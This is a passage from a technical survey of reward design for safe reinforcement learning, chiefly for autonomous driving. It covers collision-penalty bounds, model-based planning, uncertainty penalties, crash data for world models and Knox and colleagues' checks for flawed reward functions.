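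This works only if qγ^H is greater than p, which requires a clear gap between acceptable and unacceptable actions. Thomas and colleagues use a single threshold p to separate the two, and note that q then cannot exceed p. Under that definition the denominator is negative, and for rewards from 0 to 1 no penalty satisfies the condition. This difficulty arises in driving, where the risk of passing a crossing rises gradually with speed and no natural gap separates safe speeds from dangerous ones.

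Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the need for a gap by calling a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of failure. They consider tasks without discounting that end either safely or in failure. In these, a one-off penalty is large enough if it is worse than any ordinary reward and exceeds

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish, from any starting state. K is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. With rewards from 0 to 1 and D = 100 steps, the penalty is 100 if K is 1 and 10,000 if K is 0.01. The less the agent's choices affect the risk, the larger the penalty has to be to make the agent reduce it.

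This is better read as a size that is always sufficient, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact threshold. For example, if the agent gets a reward only by finishing safely, any penalty, however small, is enough. In a small grid world where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, they found that low penalties for entering lava led to more failures and high ones slowed learning.

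A designer might also accept a small risk instead of demanding the minimum, but Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty cannot reliably express this preference. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so no penalty reliably makes it take the risky action one time in ten, even if the designer would accept that rate.

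If every available action leads to a violation, the penalty can no longer prevent one. In the deterministic setting, the agent then collects what reward it can and prefers a later violation to an earlier one, because later penalties are discounted. For a car this usually means braking, which is sensible. But a fixed penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a barrier, so it does not steer the car towards the barrier.

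The dynamics model's predictions may also be wrong. To allow for this, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The agent values each action as if the worst state in the set will follow, so its estimate is never higher than the action's true value. From the derivation above, an unsafe action is always worth less than r_min/(1 − γ). If at least one action reaches that level even in the worst case, the action with the highest worst-case value must be safe. In unfamiliar situations, however, the set has to be large to be sure of containing the true state. There may then be no action that reaches the level, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

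### The SMBPO algorithm and its tests

Thomas and colleagues turned the analysis into an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It uses background planning, like DreamerV3. After collecting some initial data with random actions, the agent repeats this cycle:

1. It runs one episode with its current policy and stores the experience.
2. It refits several neural networks to all the stored experience. Each of them predicts the next state and reward.
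3. It recalculates C from the bound, using the lowest and highest rewards it has seen so far.
4. Starting from stored states, it imagines trajectories of ten steps, and picks one of the networks at random to predict each step.
5. It trains a critic and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined experience. Any state on the designer's list of violations has a fixed value of −C/(1 − γ).

The agent can therefore learn from a fall that it has only imagined, provided that the networks predict it.

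The proof uses the worst predicted outcome to value each action, but SMBPO trains on the average over the networks, so the guarantee for uncertain models does not apply to the practical algorithm. Thomas and colleagues found that the average worked better, and thought that the worst case was probably too conservative and harmed exploration. The true H is also unknown, and SMBPO uses the ten imagined steps in its place. If H were 100, C would have to be about 16 times larger (with rewards from 0 to 1).

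SMBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a common method that adds a bonus for varied actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that, with this bonus, no finite penalty makes the optimal policy perfectly safe, because the policy gives every action a probability above zero. That probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the value of the action and α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. If an unsafe action is worth 10α less than a safe one, the agent takes it about once for every 22,000 times it takes the safe one. If the temperature doubles and the gap in value stays the same, the agent takes it about once for every 148 times, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep unsafe actions as rare. Above some finite penalty, though, the most probable action is always safe, and a designer can have the trained agent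 take only that action.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, none of them a vehicle: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots were rewarded for moving forwards, with a small deduction for effort. Falling counted as a violation, or for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head, and any violation ended the episode. They compared SMBPO with four model-free methods designed for safety. One switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger, and the others constrain or penalise an estimate of the risk. They also ran MBPO, the model-based algorithm that SMBPO extends, which is equivalent to SMBPO with C = 0.

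Averaged over five runs, SMBPO reached returns similar to or better than those of the model-free methods, with a fraction of the total violations during training. This comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of having a model. MBPO, which has a model but no penalty, learned about as fast as SMBPO but had more violations, so the penalty itself made a difference. SMBPO still had some violations, as the departures from the theory would suggest.

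In a further test, they fixed C by hand instead of calculating it. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent took longer to reach high rewards. In theory, a penalty above the threshold does not affect the best policy, but in practice a very large one slowed learning by making the agent more cautious about exploring.

### Lost future reward as a penalty

When a crash ends the run, the agent also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. With γ = 0.99 and an average reward of 0.5 per step, that loss is about 50, which is more than some of the explicit penalties in the first table. So a reward function with no collision penalty can still discourage collisions.

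The bound shows when this is enough. Ending the run with no penalty is the same as setting C to 0, and the condition then becomes

r_min > r_max(1 − γ^H)

With γ = 0.99 and a top reward of 1, every ordinary step must give a reward of at least 0.096 if H is 10, and at least 0.63 if H is 100. The agent needs a steady reward large enough that losing it is a deterrent. Many simulated robot tasks provide one in the form of an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step without a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their tasks because it would have rewarded safety implicitly.

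Some designers rely only on the loss of future reward, while others add an explicit penalty. In a task for the four-legged robot Go1, *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses a step reward that is never negative and no penalty for falling, so a robot that falls loses only future reward. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 point for every safe step and ends the run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) when the agent leaves the safe set. This penalty equals the value of an endless series of safe steps, so it doubles the loss.

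If ordinary rewards are negative, the agent can gain by ending the run early. With rewards from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the one-off penalty for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6, because it must also outweigh the negative rewards that the agent avoids by crashing. The robot arm in Hao's preliminary runs may have learned to collide for this reason. A collision ended the episode, and most steps had a negative reward, for distance from the target and for time. Without the proximity and height penalties, the arm ended up colliding in 100% of its training episodes. Hao treats the result as a failure to learn and does not give a cause.

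The implicit penalty also varies over time, regardless of the harm done. It is small for an agent that has not yet learned to earn much reward, and it shrinks towards the end of a run, as Jaeger and colleagues found on nuPlan.

*DriveVLM-RL* tests the effect of removing the collision penalty by setting it to zero and retraining the agent. The agent is model-free and drove only in the CARLA simulator. Its reward at each step is a product of factors between 0 and 1 for speed, lane position, heading and stability. On ten test routes, the agent trained without the penalty completed 50% of its runs, compared with 57% for the version trained with it, and both averaged 0.2 collisions per run. Each version was trained three times, and the differences between them are well within the spread of the results.

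The researchers conclude that the agent can learn to avoid risks from its understanding of the scene alone. However, hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the agent lost its future reward. The remaining reward also contained a safety term, because the target speed fell when vision-language models rated the scene more dangerous.

Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles are a purer test because in this experiment they neither ended the episode nor carried a penalty. The researchers also retrained, under the same conditions, ChatScene-PPO, which has a reward for smooth driving, and VLM-RL, an earlier system that compares images with fixed descriptions of safe and unsafe roads. The table gives the share of recent episodes with each kind of collision at the end of training.

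| Agent, trained without a collision penalty | Vehicle collision (ends the episode) | Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle hit (no consequence) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81% | 33% |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 34% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 27% |

ChatScene-PPO hit vehicles in most of its episodes even though each crash ended its chance to earn further reward, so losing future reward is not always a large enough penalty. DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest pedestrians and riders, but it also drove a shorter distance per episode than ChatScene-PPO (865 metres against 1,390), so it had fewer chances to hit them. Its assessment of the scene may have helped, but it still hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle in more than a quarter of its episodes, so it had not learned to drive safely.

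## What an imperfect dynamics model does to a safety term

The penalties calculated in the previous section prevent harm only if the agent predicts it. Even a very large collision penalty has no effect if the model predicts that the car will miss the pedestrian. The prediction can fail because the agent looks too few steps ahead, because small errors add up, or because the model's training data contains no crashes. Optimisation makes these failures worse because it favours actions whose predicted results are better than the real ones would be.

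### Two ways to score a predicted state

An agent can score predicted states with a hand-written formula, as BADGR does, or with a learned reward predictor, as DreamerV3 does.

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reward in two ways and averages the results. Its planner drives in two simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, and compares 135 candidate action sequences every tenth of a second. One network predicts the reward directly. Another predicts the physical factors behind it, such as the car's speed and the right speed for the hazards ahead, and the planner puts these into the simulator's own reward formula. The researchers predict the factors because a single number can hide large differences between situations. A car that drives too slowly on an empty road may earn the same reward as one that goes slightly too fast near a pedestrian, but the two need opposite corrections.

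Even with an exact formula, a threshold can turn a small error in the inputs into a large error in the safety term. In NAVSIM's score, for example, the time-to-collision term drops from 1 to 0 when the time to collision falls below one second. If a car is closing on another at 10 m/s with a gap of 9.5 metres, the time to collision is 0.95 seconds and the term is 0. If the model predicts a gap of 10.5 metres, the term is 1 and the near miss is not penalised.

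Learned predictors have particular trouble with rare events. *DreamSmooth* (2023) found that reward predictors often ignored sparse rewards. In Crafter, a game with 24 sources of sparse reward, the predictor missed most of them, although the game is deterministic and the agent can observe its full state. The suggested cause is the usual training objective, which minimises squared error. If a crash carries a penalty of 100 at one step, a predictor that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 10,000. One that predicts the full penalty a step late has an error of 20,000, because it is wrong at two steps. When the exact moment of impact is hard to tell from the camera image, leaving out the crash can therefore give a lower expected error. The experiments used rewards for success, not penalties for crashes, but the arithmetic is the same.

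### How far ahead the agent looks

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres and 3.3 seconds to stop. If it approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed, a planner with a one-second horizon first predicts the collision when the obstacle is 20 metres away, and the car is already in an irrecoverable state. The table shows the outcome for several horizons, assuming perfect predictions and full braking as soon as the planner predicts the collision.

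| Planning horizon | Distance when the collision first appears | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | Hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s (45 km/h) |
| 1.6 seconds | 32 m | Hits the obstacle at 4 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 40 m | Stops with 7 m to spare |
| 3.3 seconds | 67 m | Stops with 33 m to spare |

A two-second horizon can fail even though it looks sufficient, because an agent that earns reward for progress has no reason to brake fully. It can brake just enough to push the predicted collision beyond the horizon, and repeat this at each step until full braking is no longer enough. A horizon that covers the whole stopping time plus one step prevents this, at least for a stationary obstacle, because a car that can get through that time without a collision can also stop.

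The planner in *SAFER* looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so it adds an estimate, learned from an expert driving agent, of the return beyond that horizon. The critic in DreamerV3 also estimates the return beyond the horizon. Such an estimate can let later penalties influence the decision, but it has to be accurate for the states at the end of the horizon, including the dangerous ones.

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe a case where a short planning horizon was a problem even without model error. One of their comparison methods planned 15 steps ahead using the true simulator instead of a learned model, but it struggled to keep a simulated robot clear of moving obstacles. They attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a critic to estimate later harm. The method may also have considered too few action sequences, since it evaluated only 150 at a time, compared with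 500 for their own planner.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, measured the effect of the horizon in simulated traffic. Their agent proposes the car's movement for the next half second, and a separate network, the collision critic, estimates whether a collision will follow within a set time. If the critic predicts one, the agent proposes another movement, taking into account the ones already rejected. The researchers varied how far ahead the critic looked:

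| Critic's horizon | Collision rate | Progress relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.19% | 96.53% |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.97% | 94.99% |
| 2.5 seconds | 1.68% | 94.23% |
| 3.5 seconds | 1.63% | 91.42% |

Going from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds reduced collisions by 23% and progress by 2.3 points. Going from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds reduced collisions by only another 3%, but reduced progress by another 2.8 points because the critic intervened earlier and more often.

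The trade-off also depends on the confidence threshold at which the critic intervenes. At a threshold of 0.7, the critic detected 93% of upcoming collisions, but 79% of its warnings were false, and progress fell to 77.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 made 87% of warnings correct, but the critic then missed 69% of collisions and gave only about a second's notice. Guo and colleagues chose 0.75, which still misses about a quarter of collisions.

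### Errors that grow with each step

A longer horizon also makes the predictions less accurate, because the model predicts each new state from its own previous prediction. If a model overestimates a car's braking by 0.6 m/s², a tenth of the true value in the example above, its predicted position is wrong by 0.3 metres after one second, 1.2 metres after two and 2.7 metres after three. An error of 2.7 metres is enough to make the model predict a comfortable stop when the car would actually collide.

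Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tracked this growth in a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They gave the model 32 steps of recorded motion (0.64 seconds), then let it continue from its own predictions. The model made five separate predictions of each next state. The error rose steadily and the disagreement among the five rose with it, which made disagreement a usable warning of when not to trust the model.

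How much this can distort a return follows from a result in Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. They show that the gap between a policy's predicted and real return is the discounted sum, along the predicted trajectory, of how much each wrong next state changes the value of what follows. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step the model assigns at most a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong next states. The error in the return is then at most

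γε / (1 − γ)²

For a reward predictor that is wrong by up to ε, the bound from Timor and colleagues is ε/(1 − γ), without the square. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the largest possible error is 1 for the reward predictor and 99 for the dynamics model, out of a maximum return of 100. The larger figure assumes the worst case, in which every misplaced prediction swaps a disaster for a perfect outcome. Similar errors can occur in safety problems, because a shift of half a metre can separate an ordinary drive from a fatal one.

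### Crashes missing from the data

A model that has learned only from safe driving may predict a safe ending for every situation. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on two models, Vista and GEM, which predict future camera images from the current image and the car's intended path. The test used 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a collision involving the car with the camera. Half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%.

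The predictions avoided the crash in several ways. Most often the predicted car left the path it was supposed to follow, for instance by stopping. In other cases the vehicle ahead kept pace, so the gap never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. The images could still look realistic.

The researchers then trained their own model on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. It predicted 86% of the collisions at half a second. It also predicted collisions in 8% of safe clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista, and in no more than 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. The accident videos used for training and testing were different but came from the same collection, so performance on other footage could be lower.

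To see how this affects decisions, they used each model to choose between possible paths, rating the predicted videos with a hand-written reward structured like NAVSIM's score. On 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, where one of two proposed paths succeeded and the other failed, choosing with Vista gave an average score of 0.637 and choosing with the new model gave 0.783. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959. Both models used the same reward formula, so the difference between them came from their predictions.

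They repeated the comparison on recordings from a real van. A person drove it at low speed while the researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across its path, in six trials. The models never controlled the van. For 60 moments in the recordings, each model chose between the driver's actual path and an alternative:

| Situation | Correct choice | Vista | Model trained with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
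| Dummy not yet crossing | Continue | 100% | 90% |
| Dummy entering the van's path | Brake | 30% | 100% |

In all three of its errors, the second model braked slightly early. Six trials with one kind of hazard are a small test, but a larger collision penalty could not have corrected Vista's errors. In the example the researchers show, Vista predicts that the dummy will stay at a constant distance, so there is no predicted collision to penalise.

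Crash data can come from simulators as well as accident videos. Qu and colleagues let partly trained agents drive badly and added scripted mistakes to an expert agent's driving, such as keeping the throttle open when the expert would have braked. They triggered these late-braking mistakes only while the expert could still have stopped. They recorded each run until the simulator ended it, and the expert labelled every state with the action it would have taken. Their model learned from this data to predict each candidate's probability of collision. The planner subtracts a limited penalty based on that probability. They also trained the predictor so that harder braking never raises the predicted risk. That assumption is usually sensible, but it ignores the risk of being hit from behind.

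Guo and colleagues had far fewer collisions than safe drives for training their critic, so they discarded safe examples until the numbers were equal. This keeps the critic from ignoring collisions, but it also makes them seem much more common than they are, which may partly explain the many false warnings at lower thresholds.

### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 manoeuvres, each with a true value of 10, using a model whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates is about 12.5 on average, so the planner overestimates the value of the manoeuvre it chooses by about 2.5 on average, even though the model's errors average zero. If some manoeuvres are dangerous, the dangerous ones most likely to be chosen are those whose danger the model fails to predict.

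The random errors that Timor and colleagues found not to bias learning are drawn anew each time, but a trained model repeats the same error in the same state, so a policy can learn to seek out that state. If the model overstates a danger, the agent avoids the situation and never discovers the error. If it understates the danger, the agent seeks the situation out. An agent that keeps driving will then discover the error, possibly by crashing, but an agent trained offline, only on a fixed set of recordings, will not discover it before it is deployed on the road.

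Yu and colleagues observed the effect in offline learning on simulated robots. They compared their method with and without the penalty it subtracts for model uncertainty. Each task used recordings of an agent learning to run.

| Task | Return with uncertainty penalty | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah runs, as in the recordings | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Cheetah jumps while running | 4,017 | −981 |
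| Ant runs at 30° to the recorded direction | 2,531 | 19 |

When the task matched the recordings, the penalty made almost no difference to the average. When the agent had to do something new, learning without it collapsed. (The result for jumping varied enormously between training runs, so the exact figure means little.)

### Penalising uncertainty

The penalised reward in *MOPO* is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

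where u estimates how wrong the model may be after action a in state s, and λ sets how much this counts. It has the same form as a safety term, but it measures the model's ignorance and not any harm in the world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the generic way to stop an agent from exploiting profitable outcomes that exist only in the model.

The argument for the formula starts from the gap between predicted and real return. That gap depends on the true value of each state, which the agent doesn't know. But if rewards never exceed r_max in size, no value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so the damage from one wrong prediction is at most this value times the model's error. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that u is never smaller than the true error, and set

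λ = γ × r_max / (1 − γ)

Subtracting λu at every predicted step then removes at least as much return as model error could have added. A policy's real return is therefore at least as high as its penalised return.

They also prove that the learned policy does almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If a policy has a real return of η and accumulates a total uncertainty of U along its predicted trajectory, the learned policy has a real return of at least η − 2λU. The recorded driver's policy usually stays where the model is accurate, because the model was trained on that kind of driving. So in principle the agent should do little worse than the recorded driver, and may do better.

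In practice, nobody has a u that is guaranteed to be large enough. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, as SMBPO does. Each network gives a standard deviation with its prediction, and they used the largest standard deviation as u. Other methods use the disagreement between the networks, which worked somewhat less well on Yu and colleagues' two new tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the theory gives a λ of 99 for an error measured as a probability. Because their practical u has a different scale, they tuned λ by trial and settled on values from 0.5 to 5.

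Suppose overtaking a lorry has a predicted return of 12 and a total uncertainty of 3, while staying behind it has a return of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, overtaking scores 9 and staying behind scores 8.5, so the car overtakes. With λ = 2, the scores are 6 and 8, so it stays behind. The formula does not measure whether overtaking is dangerous here. If the recordings had included more overtaking, its uncertainty would be lower and the car might overtake even with λ = 2.

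The range of workable values for λ can be narrow. Li and colleagues trained walking policies for ANYmal D with several values. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, where the robot collided or could not walk. At 2 or above, the robot stood still or made only small movements. At 1, it walked well. The reward already penalized tilting the body and knocking the knees against something, but when λ was too low, these penalties did not prevent the failures, because the policy had learned to exploit the model's errors.

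Excess caution could lead a car to drive on when it should brake or swerve, which is more dangerous than standing still. Ordinary driving data contain few emergency stops and even fewer emergency swerves, so a model's predictions for both will tend to be uncertain. An uncertainty penalty then penalises the manoeuvre that would prevent a crash but not driving on, which is common in the data. A large collision penalty can outweigh this, but only if the model predicts the collision.

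The penalty can also be too small when the prediction is most wrong. Networks trained only on crash-free driving may all predict that the pedestrian will be unharmed, so their disagreement is low. The accident study did not measure uncertainty for Vista or GEM, so how often this happens is unknown. The risk is a good reason to train on crash data as well as add a penalty.

### Changing the reward after learning the model

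BADGR and InDRiVE gave some support to the idea that a designer can change a safety term without relearning the dynamics. The experiments in *MOPO* show where this stops working. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated ant learning to run straight ahead and recalculated only the rewards, as if the aim had been to run at an angle.

| New direction | Average return in the recordings | Best return in the recordings | Return of the learned policy |
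|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

At 30°, the new policy outperformed every recorded run. At 45° it earned about 80% of the best recorded run's reward, at 60° it did no better than the average recording, and at 90° its total reward was negative. The physics was the same at every angle, but the recordings contained too little sideways running for the model to learn to predict it. Without the uncertainty penalty, the policy failed even at 30°.

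By the same reasoning, a designer can probably raise the weight on following distance and keep the same dynamics model if the recorded drivers sometimes left long gaps. Adding a term that rewards pulling onto the verge to avoid a crash is much riskier, because almost nobody in the data will have done it. A higher collision weight can cause the same problem if the best response to it is harder braking than the data contains. The designer can check for this by measuring the model's uncertainty along the trajectories that the new reward produces.

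Sometimes the model lacks a quantity that the safety term needs. Li and colleagues collected about an hour of walking data from a real robot, but the recordings had no labels for contact with the ground or other objects. The reward penalises unwanted knee contacts, so the missing labels made the rewards noisy and learning unstable. The team recommends adding simulated data in which the contacts are known.

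Changing the reward during training is also harder when the model includes the reward predictor. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) reports that such a change can backfire, because the model has to unlearn the old reward before it can learn the new one. Its solution was to have the model learn the extra term, a reward for smooth control in aerobatic flight, from the start, and to apply the term only once the agent had become proficient. A designer who expects to tune a collision weight could likewise have the model predict collisions separately and multiply the prediction by the weight afterwards.

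Even with a fixed reward, a planner will reach new states if it drives differently from the driving in its model's training data. Qu and colleagues therefore keep training their model on the planner's own driving. They found that every type of collision was rarer when they updated the reward and collision predictors along with the dynamics than when they updated the dynamics alone.

### Results from driving simulators

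*SafeDreamer* extends DreamerV3 to predict harm separately from the task reward. The designer defines harm as a cost, for example 1 for every step in a collision or off the road, and the model learns to predict it. A second critic estimates the cost beyond the 15 predicted steps. One version plans while driving by discarding action sequences whose predicted cost is above a limit and choosing the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Another trains a policy in imagination and automatically adjusts the weight on the cost during training.

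Errors in the cost predictor mattered most when the limit was strict. Huang and colleagues wanted zero cost, but the predictor may output a small positive number even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, the planner would then reject every sequence and become far too cautious. They therefore set the limit at 2 for an episode of 1,000 steps, which by their formula still requires the average predicted cost to stay below 0.002 per step.

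The version that trains a policy did well on three simulated driving tasks. The first two comparisons are with DreamerV3, which has no cost predictor, and the third is with a model-free agent whose reward includes shaping terms.

| Task | What counts as cost | *SafeDreamer* | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | Skidding | Reward 763, cost 0.04 | Reward 775, cost 580 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | Reward 25.3, cost 0.43 | Reward 32.2, cost 56.4 |
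| MetaDrive | Collisions and leaving the road | Arrives in 100% of runs, cost 2.2 | Arrives in 72% of runs, cost 14.1 |

Avoiding skids barely reduced the reward, while avoiding barriers reduced it by about a fifth. In MetaDrive, the agent learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense. However, it still spent about two steps per run in a collision or off the road (a cost of 2.2). The researchers also tested it in only ten runs, on the same road it had trained on. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar design to offline learning. A DreamerV3 model trained on recorded driving predicts future states and safety estimates, and the policy trains on those predictions.

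Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, kept the reward fixed and improved the model. Their MetaDrive agent also follows DreamerV3, with 15 imagined steps. The reward at each step is

R = (metres of progress) + 0.1 × (speed / 80 km/h) − (distance from lane centre / lane width) + R_end

R_end is −40 if the car crashes or leaves the road, and a bonus if it finishes. A crash therefore cancels the reward for 40 metres of progress, and the car also loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

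With camera images alone, the agent succeeded in 17% of its runs. In the predicted images, the car ahead blurred and jumped about, and solid yellow lines turned into dashed white ones, so neither a collision penalty nor a lane penalty could have been reliable. Training the model to predict the distance to the lane edges and the positions and speeds of up to three nearby vehicles raised success to 33%. Also giving it the car's own speed, steering angle and rate of turn raised success to 49%. Removing the parts that predict reward and the end of a run lowered it to 18%. Better prediction nearly tripled the success rate without any change to the reward, although the best agent still failed in about half of its runs.

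*CorrectionPlanner* trains on a model of how other road users react to the car. The agent first imitates recorded drivers, then practises in the model with a very simple reward for each drive:

R = progress relative to the recorded driver (at most 1) if there is no collision

R = −1 if there is a collision

In the Waymax simulator, the planner's collision rate was 1.68% when other vehicles reacted to the car and 2.43% when they followed their recorded paths. These rates are 29% and 20% lower than those of the best earlier planner in each setting. It made less progress than the fastest planner (94.2% against 98.7% in reactive traffic), mainly because it slowed down to give way.

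Most of this improvement came from combining the reward with the correction step. Imitation alone gave a collision rate of 2.34%. Adding reinforcement learning without the correction step reduced it only to 2.21%, and adding the correction step without reinforcement learning reduced it only to 2.31%. The rate fell to 1.68% only when the agent had practised correcting itself in the model and could also do so while driving.

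## Why safety is hard to specify for real vehicles, and how a reward can be tested

Even a planner that predicts every collision correctly needs a reward function that weighs collisions sensibly against progress. For example, *CorrectionPlanner* gives a reward of up to 1 for progress and −1 for a collision, so a parked car scores 0. If every drive without a collision earns the full 1, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as fewer than half of all drives end in a collision. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that can reveal such problems, several using only the reward formula, before any training. The checks do not depend on the learning algorithm, so they apply to agents with and without a dynamics model.

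### Four difficulties

A drive has many results that matter, and the designer has to measure each one and combine the measurements into a single number. Knox and colleagues tried to write measures for progress, obeying the law and the passengers' experience, and had trouble with all of them. Even progress, which looks easiest, is hard to measure well. If the car earns a share of the total reward for each part of the route it covers, a taxi that always stops exactly halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. The researchers would rather use the taxi that cancels. How much an early drop-off matters also depends on the passenger's plans, which the car is unlikely to know.

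Penalties for breaking the law include fines, time lost to police and courts, and perhaps prison, and there is no obvious way to put these on a single scale. They also leave out the harm to other people and vary by region. A car that brakes late can frighten passengers who were never in danger. Surveys would detect this, but they are unreliable and may be too disruptive after every trip, so whether a passenger uses the service again might be a better measure. Even with good measures, a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine them, for instance if a trip succeeds only when the car both arrives and avoids a collision.

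Another difficulty is that many groups have a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road. Their interests conflict, and the right balance may differ between regions and even between trips in the same car. A designer could write a separate reward for each setting, or one reward that takes the setting as an input.

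There is also no accepted way to judge whether one reward serves these people better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research that measured this. In their experience, designers usually train an agent, watch it drive and think about which parts of the reward might explain the behavior they dislike. This makes it hard to tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the learning algorithm.

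The last difficulty is that shaping rewards, which reward the agent along the way for driving that looks sensible, can change which policy is best, as they did in the boat race. It is tempting to add them because they make learning much easier. Without them, much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, when the car has arrived or failed to. A 20-minute trip at ten steps a second has 12,000 decisions before that point, and the agent has to learn which of them mattered.

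### The eight checks and the survey

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. These included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the survey |
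|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference orderings | Two drives that people and the formula rank differently | 7 of 9 formulas rated a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Indifference points | The crash risk at which driving and parking score the same | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
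| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that earns extra reward | No blatant cases |
| Missing attributes | Results that the formula leaves out | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Results that it counts twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A missing reward term, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

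Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The shaping terms in the survey included penalties for changing lanes, for not steering straight and for getting close to other vehicles. These behaviours often accompany bad driving, but a car may need to change lanes to give room to someone acting unpredictably. A fuel penalty can also conflict with safety, because it discourages accelerating out of danger. But fuel is a real cost, so a correctly weighted fuel penalty would hardly affect collisions. Steering straight, by contrast, has no value of its own, and an agent that maximises it can make the drive worse overall. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping separated it from the true reward, and only one discussed a bad effect, which was that a racing car kept to the middle of the track.

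By this standard, penalties for a short time to collision or a small gap are usually shaping as well. Yet adding them reduced collisions at simulated junctions and gave Hao's robot arm far more clearance, so leaving them out would lose these benefits. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends first writing a reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function and plotting both the true and shaped returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is following the shaping and getting worse at the task.

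To look for a loophole, the designer takes a drive in which the trained agent did something bad and compares its return with that of the same drive with the bad behaviour edited out. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably rewards the bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes, and suspect that designers had already noticed any such loopholes and adjusted the weights.

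If a reward leaves out an attribute, changes in that attribute don't affect the score. An agent rewarded for progress but not for the passengers' experience has no reason to avoid violent acceleration. Attributes can also be redundant. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. The designer can fix this by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part.

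### Comparing a crash with a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive consistently, but they often agree on which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues therefore compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They assume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. For nine of the ten papers, they estimated the undiscounted return of each outcome, assuming the car otherwise drives well. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible.

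The table shows six of the nine. All six tasks were simulated, and most of the agents were model-free.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CIRL, city driving in CARLA | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Learned manoeuvres with a motion planner, in CARLA | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
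| Junction with hidden traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

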